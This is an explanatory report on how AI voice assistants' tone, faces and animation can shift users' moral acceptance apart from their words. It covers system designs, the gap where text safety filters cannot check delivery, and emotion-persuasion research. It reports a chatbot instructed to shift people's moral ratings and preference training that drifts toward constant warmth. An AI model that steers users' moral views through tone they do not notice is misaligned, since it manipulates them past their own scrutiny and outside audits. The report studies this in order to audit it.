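# Emotion expressed by AI assistants as an unaudited channel of persuasion

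## What an assistant's displayed emotion is, and the claim made about it

Many AI assistants now speak their answers aloud, and some have an animated face or a robot's body. A voice or face conveys emotion along with the words, and that emotion might change what a listener believes, chooses or finds morally acceptable.

Someone who suspects their partner of lying might ask a voice assistant whether it would be acceptable to read the partner's messages. The assistant replies, "That depends on what the two of you have agreed about privacy." It could say this warmly, with a light lift at the end, or flatly, or slowly in a lowered, concerned voice. The transcript would be the same each time, yet the user might take the warm version as something close to permission and the concerned one as a warning.

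Those twelve words are the **stated answer**, meaning what a written transcript of the assistant's speech would preserve. **Displayed emotion** (often called "affect" in the technical literature) is the emotion a listener or viewer would read from the assistant's voice, face, movement or on-screen animation, whether or not the system feels anything. Here it is in the **prosody**, meaning the pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and pauses of speech. An assistant can also display emotion without a voice. *Anger Speaks Louder?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an assistant's written replies in plain chat balloons with the same replies in balloons that moved in an angry or a sad way. When the displayed emotion agrees with the stated answer, or a face agrees with a voice, the two are **congruent**. Listeners seem to expect a match between what a voice is talking about and how it sounds,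 according to *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025).

**Moral acceptance** is how far a person judges an action permissible. Researchers usually measure it with a rating or a yes-or-no choice. To test whether delivery affects it in the messages example, a researcher could randomly assign users to the warm, flat or concerned version, ask them how acceptable the snooping is on a seven-point scale, and compare the averages. Studies often report the result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points and the warm group's average is 0.3 points higher than the flat group's, *d* is 0.2.

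**Persuasion**, finally, means any intended or designed change in another's belief, attitude or choice, whether by fair or unfair means. If a company gave its assistant a warm voice only to make it pleasant, and the warmth unintentionally made users less concerned about privacy, that would be influence. It would be persuasion if somebody chose the tone for that effect.

### What to keep apart from displayed emotion

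Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the MIT Media Laboratory, distinguished a person's emotional state from their emotional experience (what they consciously perceive of the state) and their emotional expression (what they reveal of it, willingly or not). Nobody can observe another person's state directly, so people guess at it from the expression. An assistant's displayed emotion is expression in this sense, without the assumption that a state lies behind it. Whether AI systems feel anything is a separate question. A developer can give an assistant a worried tone with no worry behind it, and the listener may still infer worry from it. Picard doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings, but was willing to bet that they would one day be better than humans at feigning them. *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, by Anna Tuschling and Eva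 Weber-Guskar, observes that the field that grew from Picard's report has modelled some of the functions of emotions but has not aimed at their felt quality.

Emotional wording and punctuation are part of the stated answer. If the assistant says "I'm so sorry, that sounds painful", a transcript includes the sympathy. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports an online experiment on charitable giving in which 360 people dealt with chatbots whose wording differed in attitude, authority and reasoning. The chatbots' personalities had no direct effect on donations, though they did change participants' emotional state and perceptions. These results are about text, as are those in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 53 participants spoke to a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings of immoral acts. The chatbot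 replied only in writing "to prevent vocal tone effects", and the ratings still moved in the direction the researchers had chosen. Since words alone can do this, a claim about displayed emotion has to be about what the display adds to them.

Recognising the user's emotion is a separate task, and it takes up much of the current research on speech models. *Hear2Act* (2026) surveys the benchmarks and notes that they typically test whether a model identifies the emotion in a user's voice and whether its reply suits that emotion. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) has a typical design. It uses 189 neutral user remarks, each spoken in two contrasting emotions, and the model must choose which of two replies fits the tone. Even a perfect score on this test would not show how the model's own tone affects the listener.

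Recognizing emotion and displaying it can also be separate in practice. *RoleBreak* (2026) tests how well speech models stay in character over long conversations, using the same user lines re-recorded in neutral, happy, angry and sad styles. Changing the style moved the tested model's score for keeping its persona by 5.6 points, but its score for emotion in its own speech by only 0.5. Some designs deliberately link recognition and display. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, 2026) presents a voice assistant that infers the user's emotion and adapts its reply. The assistant also accepts an emotion from outside, as a pair of numbers for valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how excited). Its training data match a single neutral question with several replies, each conditioned on a different emotion.

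A voice also has qualities that are not emotions. Some, such as apparent gender and age, stay the same from one answer to the next, while displayed emotion can change within a sentence. An experimenter who compares a cheerful young woman's voice with a solemn old man's has changed at least three things: emotion, age and gender. Zhang and colleagues chose animated balloons partly because balloons suggest no particular race or gender. Confidence and authority are harder to hold constant, because the tone, pitch and rhythm of synthetic speech affect how credible and competent it seems as well as how warm, according to earlier studies summarized in *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* A voice that slows down to sound sad may therefore also sound unsure, and listeners who discount its advice may be responding to the apparent uncertainty rather than the sadness.

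### The claim as five premises

The claim is that displayed emotion works on users' moral views through a channel that nobody checks. It breaks into five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI assistants display emotion.
2. The display can vary while the stated answer stays the same.
3. Displays change users' moral acceptance.
4. Some of this influence is objectionable.
5. Present checks miss it.

Therefore developers, or people outside the companies, should test displays for their effect on moral acceptance and, where needed, limit them.

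All the premises are empirical except the fourth, which is ethical. They differ a good deal in how much support they need and how much they have.

Companies advertise that their assistants display emotion, so this is hardly in dispute. AI News' *ChatGPT's Voice Mode Upgrade Sounds More Human—and Adds Live Translation* lists better expression of "sarcasm or empathy" among the improvements OpenAI announced for ChatGPT's speech. But only listeners can settle which emotion an assistant displays, because the definition depends on the audience. If a designer aims for empathy and listeners hear condescension, the displayed emotion is condescension.

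The premise that an assistant's displayed emotion can be separated from its answer has two readings. The weak one is that an experimenter can hold the words constant and vary the delivery, which Zhang and colleagues did. The strong one is that the makers of real products choose the words and the delivery through separate processes. This happens in at least some cases. For example, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) tells developers that they can shape a voice agent's tone through written instructions while a separate text model does the reasoning. A test needs only the weak reading, but the strong one matters for responsibility because a person or a process could then change the tone without anyone reviewing the answer again.

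The argument depends mostly on the premise about moral acceptance, and the direct evidence for it is thin. Researchers have more often shown that people take moral advice from machines. In Wolff's dissertation studies at the University of Regensburg, altruistic and egoistic advice both changed people's decisions in everyday moral dilemmas, and advice from an AI was as persuasive as advice from a human. This makes an effect of tone more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. There is also some reason to expect a weak effect. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people attribute less mind to AI than to other humans and respond to it with less emotion on moral matters. If so, a concerned tone may move people less when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a friend. The review covers AI in general, though, and does not compare tones.

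An experiment alone cannot establish that an influence is objectionable. If the user in the example had asked about installing hidden tracking software on the partner's phone, a good adviser might well sound concerned, and a cheerful tone would be a failure. The ethical premise is therefore only that *some* influence of this kind is wrong. It is hard to say where fair persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and philosophers dispute the definition of manipulation. Evidence can still help answer that question, particularly evidence about whether people notice the influence. IEAI's *Pandora's Bots?*, in its account of a 2025 talk by the psychologist Eyal Aharoni, reports that people tend to underestimate how much an AI's moral advice influences them. Teng and colleagues found that participants rated the chatbot that was influencing their judgements about as likeable and convincing as a neutral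 one. Both findings concern the advice and its wording, so it remains an open question whether people are any better at noticing the influence of a tone of voice.

The last premise, that displayed emotion is unaudited, is hard to prove because developers may run audits without publishing them. An audit here means a systematic check of a system's behaviour, or of its effect on users, against a stated standard. A single published audit of the right kind would weaken the premise considerably.

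The conclusion includes two recommendations, testing emotional displays and limiting them, and the second needs more support. Testing takes little effort and makes sense as soon as an effect on moral acceptance is plausible, since a test would show whether the effect exists. Limiting a display takes something away from users who may like it or benefit from it, so it requires evidence that the particular display changes moral acceptance and an argument that this kind of change is objectionable.

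### Three research traditions

The ethical side of the argument comes mainly from affective computing, which Picard defined in the 1995 report as computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions. The report sorted computers by whether they could express emotion and whether they could perceive it. At the time, the most advanced computers with any emotional ability could express emotion but not perceive it, and examples ranged from the Macintosh's smiling disk icon to synthetic speech with adjustable emotion. Picard left a computer's power to induce emotion in its user out of the scheme, reasoning that all media already have that power and that the open questions were how deliberately, how directly and for what purpose it is used. When a student asked whether the subject was better left alone, Picard replied that the worst outcome of recognising and inducing emotion might be "emotion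 manipulation for malicious purposes", something already common in cinema, marketing and politics. Picard's 1997 book included a chapter on such concerns, including manipulation and privacy. Roddy Cowie later wrote in *Ethical issues in affective computing*, a handbook chapter for people in the field, that the ethical literature dealt more with producing emotion than with perceiving it. Cowie also reported a British research council's principle that nobody should use a robot's "illusion of emotions" to exploit vulnerable users. The emphasis has since moved. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar name data protection and privacy as one of the most widespread criticisms and say that automated emotion recognition attracts particular suspicion, although the older debate over whether simulated emotion deceives people continues.

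Experiments on influence came from human-robot interaction and from research on computers that talk. In the 1990s Cynthia Breazeal, also at MIT, built Kismet, a robot head that moved its ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips to simulate emotion. Around the same time Clifford Nass and colleagues replaced one of the people in classic tests of social behaviour with a computer and, as Picard recounts, repeatedly found that the human results still held. Later studies tested whether artificial agents could change what people do. Guo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment on children conforming to a group of robots and a 2022 study of whether an AI agent's broad smile increases charitable giving. Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025) extended this research to moral decisions, which they regard as dependent on the social setting. Early voice assistants gave researchers less emotion to study, because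 they turned speech into text before composing a reply and, according to OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, "ignored cues such as tone and pacing". That changed in May 2024, when OpenAI publicly demonstrated GPT-4o, which Live Science's *OpenAI unveils huge upgrade to ChatGPT that makes it more eerily human* described as speaking with a command of subtle emotional cues. By July 2026 more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), though that figure includes people who only dictate and don't hear a spoken reply.

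## How an assistant's tone and face can be chosen apart from its answer

In 2020 a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt demonstrated Alfie, a robot with a human-looking face that answered moral questions aloud. Users asked questions in a fixed form, such as "Should I..." or "Is it okay to...", and Alfie replied with a yes, a no or something neutral. The robot's answer and its facial expression came from separate calculations, and only the one for the answer concerned right and wrong (Turan, Schramowski and colleagues, *Alfie*, 2020).

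Both calculations used sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The model is trained so that texts with related meanings have arrows pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of relatedness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

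The answer came from a program called the Moral Choice Machine, in the version that Schramowski, Turan and colleagues describe in *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019). In its simplest form the program takes a question *q* and two opposite replies, *a* ("Yes, you should") and *b* ("No, you should not"), and computes

bias(*q*, *a*, *b*) = cos(*a*, *q*) − cos(*b*, *q*).

A positive result means the question is closer to the yes. The program repeats this for ten phrasings, including "Is it okay to...?" and "Is it polite to...?", and averages the results. The 2019 paper added a second method, which finds a single direction in the embedding space that separates verbs like "smile" from verbs like "murder" and scores an action by its position along that direction. Nobody gave the program moral rules, so its scores reflect the text that the embedding model learned from. The scores are uneven. The program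 correctly rated "kill time" as acceptable, but it also scored it above "help old people" and rated travelling to Germany as unacceptable.

Alfie's developers scaled the moral score to run from −1 to 1. The robot said no if the score was below −0.1, said yes if it was above 0.1, and gave a neutral reply otherwise. The software also compared the user's question with eight emotion words (anger, confusion, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, satisfaction and surprise) and picked the most similar one. That word set the facial expression and the pitch and speed of the voice, but the head movement followed the answer.

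Alfie's face could conflict with its answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Someone asks, "Should I kill time before my flight?" Suppose the question's average similarity is 0.62 to the yes replies and 0.41 to the no replies. The difference of 0.21 is above the cut-off, so Alfie says yes and presumably nods. Suppose also that, of the eight emotion words, the question is most similar to "fear", at 0.34, because "kill" and "flight" both turn up in frightening stories. "Joy" is next at 0.31, and the other six are lower. Alfie would then look fearful while saying yes and nodding.

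A user might take that face as a warning or might ignore it. The two-page paper describes a demonstration and doesn't report any test of how the face affected people. Alfie sometimes asked users whether they agreed with its answer, and the developers saved the replies to retrain the moral score. If a fearful face made people less willing to agree, the database would have recorded their reaction to the face as a judgement about the answer, which could have hidden the face's effect.

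### From chained models to GPT-Live

The oldest common design for a voice assistant is a **cascaded voice system**, in which one model transcribes speech, another writes the reply and a third speaks it. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI. The speaking model can take separate instructions. OpenAI's *Text to speech*, a guide for developers, shows one field for the text and another for the style, with the sample instruction "Speak in a cheerful and positive tone." Developers can also ask for whispering or for changes in emotional range, intonation and speed. A developer who applied the cheerful instruction to a whole product would be asking for the same tone in a recipe and in advice about reading a partner's messages. Some customers can create a custom voice from a recording of up to 30 seconds, and the guide warns that the model copies the recording's "tone, cadence,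 energy, pauses, habits". An actor's mood during the recording could therefore affect how later answers sound.

PRISM, a research system that Zhang, Yang and colleagues presented in *PRISM* (2026), restores the user's tone, which a plain cascade loses in transcription. The first component transcribes the speech and also estimates the speaker's emotion, loudness, pauses and hesitation. It combines some of these into a certainty score,

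*c* = 0.55*r* + 0.25(1 − *p*) + 0.20(1 − *f*),

where *r* is the speaking rate, *p* the share of silence and *f* the rate of filler words such as "um", each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A slow speaker with many pauses and some fillers (*r* = 0.125, *p* = 0.4, *f* = 0.5) would score about 0.32. A quick, fluent one (*r* = 0.75, *p* = 0.1, *f* = 0) would score about 0.84.

A language model then receives the transcript and a written description of how the user sounded. It writes the reply and names a target emotion and intensity, so the initial delivery is chosen together with the words. The speaking component then adjusts that delivery to the user. If the user sounds unsure or pauses often, it weakens the prosody to sound gentler, and it adds short pauses for users who pause a lot. Two users could therefore hear the same sentence, with the same target emotion, delivered differently. Somebody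 who asked hesitantly about reading a partner's messages would hear a softer "That depends" than somebody who asked briskly. The softer delivery may be kind, but it could also make a caution easier to miss.

PRISM checks the written reply against a description of the user's prosody and suggests changes where the two don't fit. This check happens before the system generates any speech, so it cannot catch a mismatch between the reply and the finished audio. The developers later had three specialists in empathetic dialogue rate 100 samples for qualities that included how well the audio matched the text. They did not measure whether the delivery changed what a listener believed.

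A **speech-to-speech model** takes in audio and produces audio, generating the words and the delivery together. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode used such a model. Google's current voice models also generate speech directly, and Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes an option called affective dialog, which lets the Gemini model adapt its response style to the expression and tone of the user's speech. A developer turns it on by setting one value to "true". Response style could include word choice as well as the sound of the voice, so the option may well change the stated answer too.

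Some models that work as a single system produce the words in one part and the voice in another. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a "Thinker" that writes the text and a "Talker" that turns it into speech. Both have access to the conversation so far, but each can have its own system prompt (a standing instruction), so a developer can control the style of the response and the style of the audio independently. The report gives a practical reason for the split, which is that outside software, such as a safety filter, can alter the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it. A filter placed there can remove a bad sentence but can't check the tone of voice, because the Talker hasn't produced any speech yet. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a Talker that varies its prosody, loudness and emotion as the conversation develops.

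GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, divides the work differently. One model conducts the conversation. It is full-duplex, meaning it can listen while it speaks, and many times a second it chooses whether to speak, wait, interrupt or use a tool. It can answer simple questions alone. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, it passes the task to another model, at launch GPT-5.5, and keeps talking until the result comes back. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes this as decoupling "talking" from deeper "thinking".

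OpenAI intends to update the background model as it releases newer ones, so it could replace the model that works out hard answers without changing the one that speaks them. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model does it. For a hard question, then, the background model's training mostly determines what the answer says, and the speaking model's training determines how it sounds. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the two models share the conversation's context even though OpenAI serves them separately. The article lists the architecture and training data among the undisclosed details, so outsiders can't tell whether the background model, GPT-5.5, returns any guidance about tone with its results.

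GPT-Live also makes small sounds to show attention, such as "mhmm" or "yeah", while the user is still speaking, and these can come before it has an answer to give. Someone explaining why they want to look through their partner's phone might hear an encouraging "yeah" halfway through and take it for agreement. The written record may not include that "yeah". Uberti and Malkani explain that a server divides the continuous speech into separate messages, and that a brief "mm hmm" over the user's speech should not necessarily become one. The app's display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems rely on these messages.

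GPT-Live is a mass-market product. OpenAI made it the default for ChatGPT Voice, with a smaller version for people on the free plan. OpenAI says people already use ChatGPT's voice features for things such as everyday help, language practice, bedtime stories and chatting on a commute. It doesn't list moral advice, and it is unclear how often people ask for it aloud.

### Animated characters

An animated face gives the software another output to control. In October 2025, Microsoft introduced Mico, an optional animated character for voice conversations with its Copilot assistant (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft says Mico changes colour "to reflect your interactions" and shows support through animation and expressions. It also says Copilot will sometimes push back on users. Mico might still look supportive while Copilot advises a user against something, depending on how closely Microsoft has tied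 the animation to the content of the reply.

xAI's chatbot Grok has more strongly drawn characters. The Independent's *Musk's AI launches two animated 'companions'* describes Ani, a flirtatious anime girl, and Bad Rudy, a vulgar red panda that encourages chaotic behaviour. Both have a voice as well as animation, and users must opt in. A character of this sort has an emotional style before anyone asks it a question. The style probably affects the wording too, so comparing Ani's advice with plain Grok's would not isolate the effect of the display.

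### Three senses of "independent"

The claim that an assistant's display is independent of its answer, which these designs might suggest, could mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

"Chosen apart" can mean that one piece of software produces the words and another produces the voice or face. A diagram of the system is enough to establish this. It is true of cascaded systems and of the Thinker and Talker. It is partly true of GPT-Live, which separates conversation from hard reasoning, but whose voice model still produces both the words and the sound that the user hears.

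The modules can also have separate training goals, so that feedback on the delivery doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, and vice versa. The Qwen team trained its two parts in separate stages. The Thinker's later training included coding, reasoning and keeping a consistent persona over long conversations. The Talker learned from more than 20 million hours of speech and then from people's preferences. The goals were not completely separate, because the team also wanted speech that suited its context.

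The strictest meaning is statistical independence given the question. Let *Q* stand for everything the user supplies, including tone of voice, *A* for the stated answer and *D* for the displayed emotion. The display and the answer are independent given the question if

P(*A*, *D* | *Q*) = P(*A* | *Q*) × P(*D* | *Q*).

Someone could play the same recorded question to an assistant many times and sort the replies into yeses and noes. If the yeses and noes were equally likely to sound warm, warmth would be independent of the answer for that question. Determining this requires repeated sampling, which a system diagram can't replace.

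Separate modules can easily fail this test. If a speech model picks its tone from the text it is given, a reassuring sentence will tend to come out in a reassuring voice, even if a different model wrote it. In PRISM the language model chooses the words and the target emotion together, so the two are probably linked even though a different component does the speaking. Alfie passes only trivially, because its calculations, as the paper describes them, involve no chance. The same question always gets the same answer and the same face, so there is no variation to correlate.

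Display and answer can still be correlated across questions, because both depend on the question. Suppose a robot like Alfie is asked 100 questions, half about harmful acts and half about pleasant ones. It says no to 90 per cent of the harmful acts and 10 per cent of the pleasant ones. It shows a negative face for 80 per cent of the harmful acts and 20 per cent of the pleasant ones, and within each half the face is independent of the answer. Over all 100 questions, 74 per cent of the noes would come with a negative face, against 26 per cent of the yeses. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. The face would match the answer about three times in four, even though the question is the only link between them. A user could reasonably come to treat the face as a guide to the answer, and would then be misled about one time in four.

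The argument about persuasion requires only that the same answer can come with more than one emotional display, even if the displays and answers aren't statistically independent. A display that is independent of the answer may still be harmful. If an assistant sounded equally warm on every answer, its warmth would be statistically independent of the answers, because a constant is independent of everything, but it might still make users more accepting of whatever they had asked about.

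### Training on what listeners prefer

Training might also produce constant warmth without anyone intending it. The Qwen team tuned its Talker with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs of outputs that people had compared. DPO makes the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, while penalising large departures from the original model.

Suppose that the two outputs in a pair have identical words, one spoken warmly and one flatly, and that listeners prefer the warm one 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the model begins by using each delivery half the time. If these are the only two options, the odds of a warm delivery in the model that best satisfies the DPO objective are

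(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/*β*),

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model would speak warmly about 98 per cent of the time. A mild preference among listeners has turned into a near-constant habit. Real training stops short of the ideal solution and covers many kinds of conversation at once, so this is an indication of the direction of the pressure and says little about its size.

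*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that OpenAI built human evaluations of "pleasantness" and conversational flow for GPT-Live, and that raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7 per cent of the time. The raters compared finished models, so this does not show that OpenAI trained on their ratings. But a company that judges its releases partly on pleasantness has a reason to make them pleasant.

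Preference training could also do the opposite. Most listeners would presumably mark down a cheerful voice reading out a cancer diagnosis, and a model trained on their choices would learn to match its tone to its content. The outcome probably depends on what raters hear and what they are asked. A rater comparing short clips for enjoyment has little reason to penalise a warm delivery of a moral caution, but one who knows the whole situation might do so. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how the same model delivers serious answers before and after preference training, so a tilt towards enjoyable delivery is plausible but has not been shown.

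### Whether the user's tone reaches the decision

Researchers have looked more closely at the opposite effect, that of the user's voice on the assistant's behaviour. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in simulated phone calls. In each call, the caller's words pointed to one action and the caller's delivery to another. A crying caller told an emergency dispatcher that nothing was wrong, a frightened caller authorised a bank transfer of $8,400, and a sarcastic caller agreed to volunteer at a food drive. Each call also had a control version, with the same opening words spoken in a calm or sincere voice.

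The systems acted on the words alone. Over five runs each, all four closed every call with the crying caller and enrolled every sarcastic volunteer, and together they approved 19 of the 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice. They could often detect the emotion they failed to act on. When asked directly about a recording, three of the four reliably identified the distress, fear or sarcasm. After the systems were told not to rely on the words alone when the voice signalled distress, coercion or insincerity, they escalated 15 of the 20 bank transfers. The instruction made almost no difference to the emergency call, where the systems mentioned the caller's distress more often but still closed 19 of the 20 calls.

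That study was small, with three scenarios and five runs per condition, and a larger one gives a more mixed picture. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 systems on 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, such as a medical monitor beeping behind a request to disconnect the electricity. When the sound called for a protective step, the systems carried out the routine request 41 per cent of the time, and they overreacted to ordinary calls 12 per cent of the time. Of the 23 systems that could also run on a written transcript, 11 acted on the audio measurably more than a system that only read the words. So some current systems do use what they hear, mainly in scenarios that spelled out the relevant rule. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the voice-AI company Hume AI, similarly found that access to audio did not guarantee that an agent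 would use the emotion in it, and that some agents still relied largely on the transcript.

In the phone-call experiments, Bartelds and colleagues varied the caller's voice, not the system's, and did not examine whether the system changed anyone's mind. The experiments are about responding to a user's emotion, which is a separate task from displaying one.

If an assistant's answer depends mostly on the user's words while its delivery adapts to the user's voice, a frightened user and a calm one who say the same thing would hear the same advice in different tones. The frightened user might take a gentle tone as a sign that the assistant had accounted for their fear in its advice, when it had only adjusted its delivery. How often this happens is unknown, because Bartelds and colleagues scored the systems' decisions and Mangla scored the software actions the systems took, but neither compared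 these with how the systems sounded.

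## How another's emotion changes a person's judgement

A user asks a voice assistant whether it would be all right to sell a birthday present from a friend, and the assistant replies, "That is permissible," in a disapproving voice. Psychologists have described several ways that voice could change how morally acceptable the user finds the sale. The user might treat the disapproval as evidence about the act, catch a bad mood from it, or form an impression of the speaker's confidence or warmth. People may also argue back less when they think an AI is talking, which would be an effect of the machine more than the voice. Nearly all the experiments behind these ideas deal with games, products, sports or table manners, so applying them to moral questions means assuming that the effects carry over.

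### Emotion as evidence about the act

The social psychologist Gerben van Kleef set out the theory of emotions as social information (EASI) in *How emotions regulate social life* (2009). The theory holds that a display of emotion can cause an emotional reaction in observers or lead them to infer something about the other person, the situation or themselves. Van Kleef and Côté write in *The Social Effects of Emotions* (2022) that inference has more influence when observers are willing and able to think carefully about the display and find it appropriate. In one laboratory study they review, a leader gave work groups the same feedback while looking and sounding either happy or angry. Groups with the happy leader concluded that they had performed better.

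Such inferences depend on **appraisal**, which is a person's evaluation of an event against their own goals. Somebody who dislikes an outcome and blames another person for it tends to feel anger, while somebody who blames themselves tends to feel regret. Celso de Melo, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues at the University of Southern California proposed that observers run this process backwards:

appraisal: (event, mental state) → emotion

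reverse appraisal: (event, emotion) → mental state

In a 2014 experiment, how often people cooperated with an animated character depended on what it seemed to be smiling about. *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, by de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, describes how 40 people played 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Their opponent was a character called Ethan, who betrayed them in the first round and then copied their previous move. One version of Ethan smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful after exploiting the player. Another version did the reverse. Players cooperated 45 per cent of the time with the first version and 24 per cent of the time with the second.

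A follow-up with 926 people compared Ethan's face with typed sentences. Participants imagined a round of mutual cooperation and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely Ethan was to cooperate next. The average rating was 3.70 with no reaction, 4.93 with a smile, 4.68 with the sentence "I like this outcome", and 4.50 with both. The smile therefore raised the rating about as much as the sentence did, and adding it to the sentence raised it no further. When Ethan had just exploited the player, a smile made no measurable difference, perhaps because the exploitation had already made Ethan's intentions clear.

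If assistants work the same way, tone should matter most when the words don't make the speaker's view clear. "That is permissible" doesn't show whether the speaker approves, since people call many acts permissible even though they would think badly of someone who did them. Tone should matter much less with "Yes, it's yours now, and your friend would want you to have the money", because those words already suggest approval.

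Inference and mood are hard to separate, because a happy reaction to something could make people like it through either one. In *The Persuasive Power of Emotions*, Van Kleef, van den Berg and Heerdink (2015) separated them by telling students about a plan to drop bobsleighing from the Olympics and presenting another person's happy or sad reaction to the plan. The students viewed bobsleighing more favourably after a sad reaction than after a happy one, presumably because sadness at losing something implies that it was worth having. If they had simply caught the mood, the happy reaction should have improved their view of the sport. Across five experiments, the researchers presented emotions through written words, emoticons, photographs of faces, and film clips with face and voice. EASI predicts effects in the same direction in every medium, which would include the angry chat balloons that Zhang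 and colleagues tested.

In the same series, the effect weakened when participants had to hold other information in mind, which fits the idea that they were drawing an inference. Anger at the topic made participants' attitudes to it more negative, while anger at their own attitude made that attitude more positive. A user who has admitted feeling guilty about selling the present might therefore take the disapproval as impatience with the guilt, and end up more comfortable with the sale.

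The closest evidence to moral judgement concerns norms. In *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess (2015) showed 1,135 people in Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States three photographs of a tea ceremony. Two members of a group held the cup in one way and a third held it differently, while the onlookers seemed angry, sad or neutral. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how far the group saw the third person as breaking a norm. The average ratings were 3.82 for anger, 3.17 for sadness and 2.24 for neutral faces, although in Greece the ratings for anger and sadness were about equal. Participants were rating what the group thought, so a high rating doesn't show that they themselves saw anything wrong with holding the cup in one hand.

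The kind of disapproval also matters. In experiments by Heerdink, Koning and colleagues (*Emotions as guardians of group norms*, 2019), anger made observers relatively more likely to infer a rule about harming others, and disgust a rule about purity. If an assistant says "permissible" angrily, the user might think of the friend's hurt feelings, whereas if it says so with disgust, the user might think that selling any gift is sordid.

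### Catching the speaker's mood

**Emotional contagion** occurs when people come to feel the emotions that others display. **Affect as information** means treating one's mood as evidence about whatever one is considering. If both operate, the assistant's voice lowers the user's mood, and the user mistakes the bad feeling for a reaction to selling the present.

Contagion can happen through sound alone. Van Kleef and Côté cite a 1976 study in which people felt more depressed after a telephone conversation with a depressed person than after one with someone who was not. How contagion happens is less clear. The traditional account is that people unconsciously copy an expression and then feel the matching emotion. In one test, participants did copy the expressions they saw in video clips, but the copying did not explain the moods they caught. Copying also depends on the relationship. People who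 expected to cooperate with someone copied that person's smiles and grimaces, while people who expected to compete showed the opposite pattern.

The classic experiment on affect as information is a 1983 telephone survey by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. People reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer began by asking about the weather. The question gave people an explanation for their mood, so they no longer used it to judge their lives.

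This route looks weak for moral judgement. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available experiments in which researchers made people feel disgust that had nothing to do with the act being judged. The disgust made moral judgements harsher by a *d* of only 0.11, and the effect vanished when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. A voice would have to change the listener's mood, and the mood would then have to change the judgement. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disapproving tone lowers a listener's mood by 0.3 standard deviations, and that a full standard deviation of mood moves moral ratings by 0.1. The combined effect would be a *d* of 0.03, and an experiment would need more than 17,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Any realistic figures would also give a small combined effect.

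### Impressions of the speaker

Delivery also affects what listeners think of the speaker, and there is good evidence for this route from experiments that held the words constant. In *How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019), 24 people read a favourable review of a television aloud twice, once normally and once in whatever style they thought would persuade a listener to buy it. Each of 713 listeners heard one recording, and those who heard a reading meant to persuade liked the television slightly more (*d* = 0.15). The effect was 0.18 in a second experiment, with more speakers and 1,104 listeners, and 0.28 in a third, in which 1,086 listeners heard speakers read out recommendations they had written themselves for a short task.

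In the fourth experiment, 1,313 listeners chose between two tasks. Persuasive delivery raised the share who picked the recommended task from 76 to 81 per cent, a *d* of about 0.19. The experiment used only two speakers, so the result may be partly due to their particular voices. All of these effects are small. At a *d* of 0.2, a random listener to the persuasive version would give a higher rating than a random listener to the normal version about 56 per cent of the time.

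The persuasive readings were louder and varied more in loudness, which made the speakers seem more confident. Listeners noticed that the speakers were trying to persuade them and were influenced anyway. A notice that the manufacturer had paid the speaker lowered listeners' opinion of the television but did not measurably weaken the effect of the voice.

Van Zant and Berger then asked why confidence persuades. Listeners' belief that the speaker really liked the task explained the effect of confidence on their choices. The persuasive delivery also made speakers seem more likeable, more knowledgeable and slightly pushier, but these impressions did not explain the effect. This route therefore partly overlaps with inference, since listeners used the voice to work out what the speaker thought. The evidence for this explanation is statistical, because the researchers measured listeners' impressions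 but did not vary them separately.

In all of these recordings, the speaker's voice matched the words. In the example they conflict, and the prediction depends on how the disapproval sounds. A loud, firm "That is permissible" may sound displeased but certain, and the certainty supports the word "permissible", so acceptance could rise. A slow, quiet version sounds reluctant and unsure, so acceptance should fall. Van Zant and Berger also suggest that signs of competence, such as quick speech and few pauses, may matter more when people think a question has a correct answer, and people disagree about whether moral questions do.

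### Arguing back less

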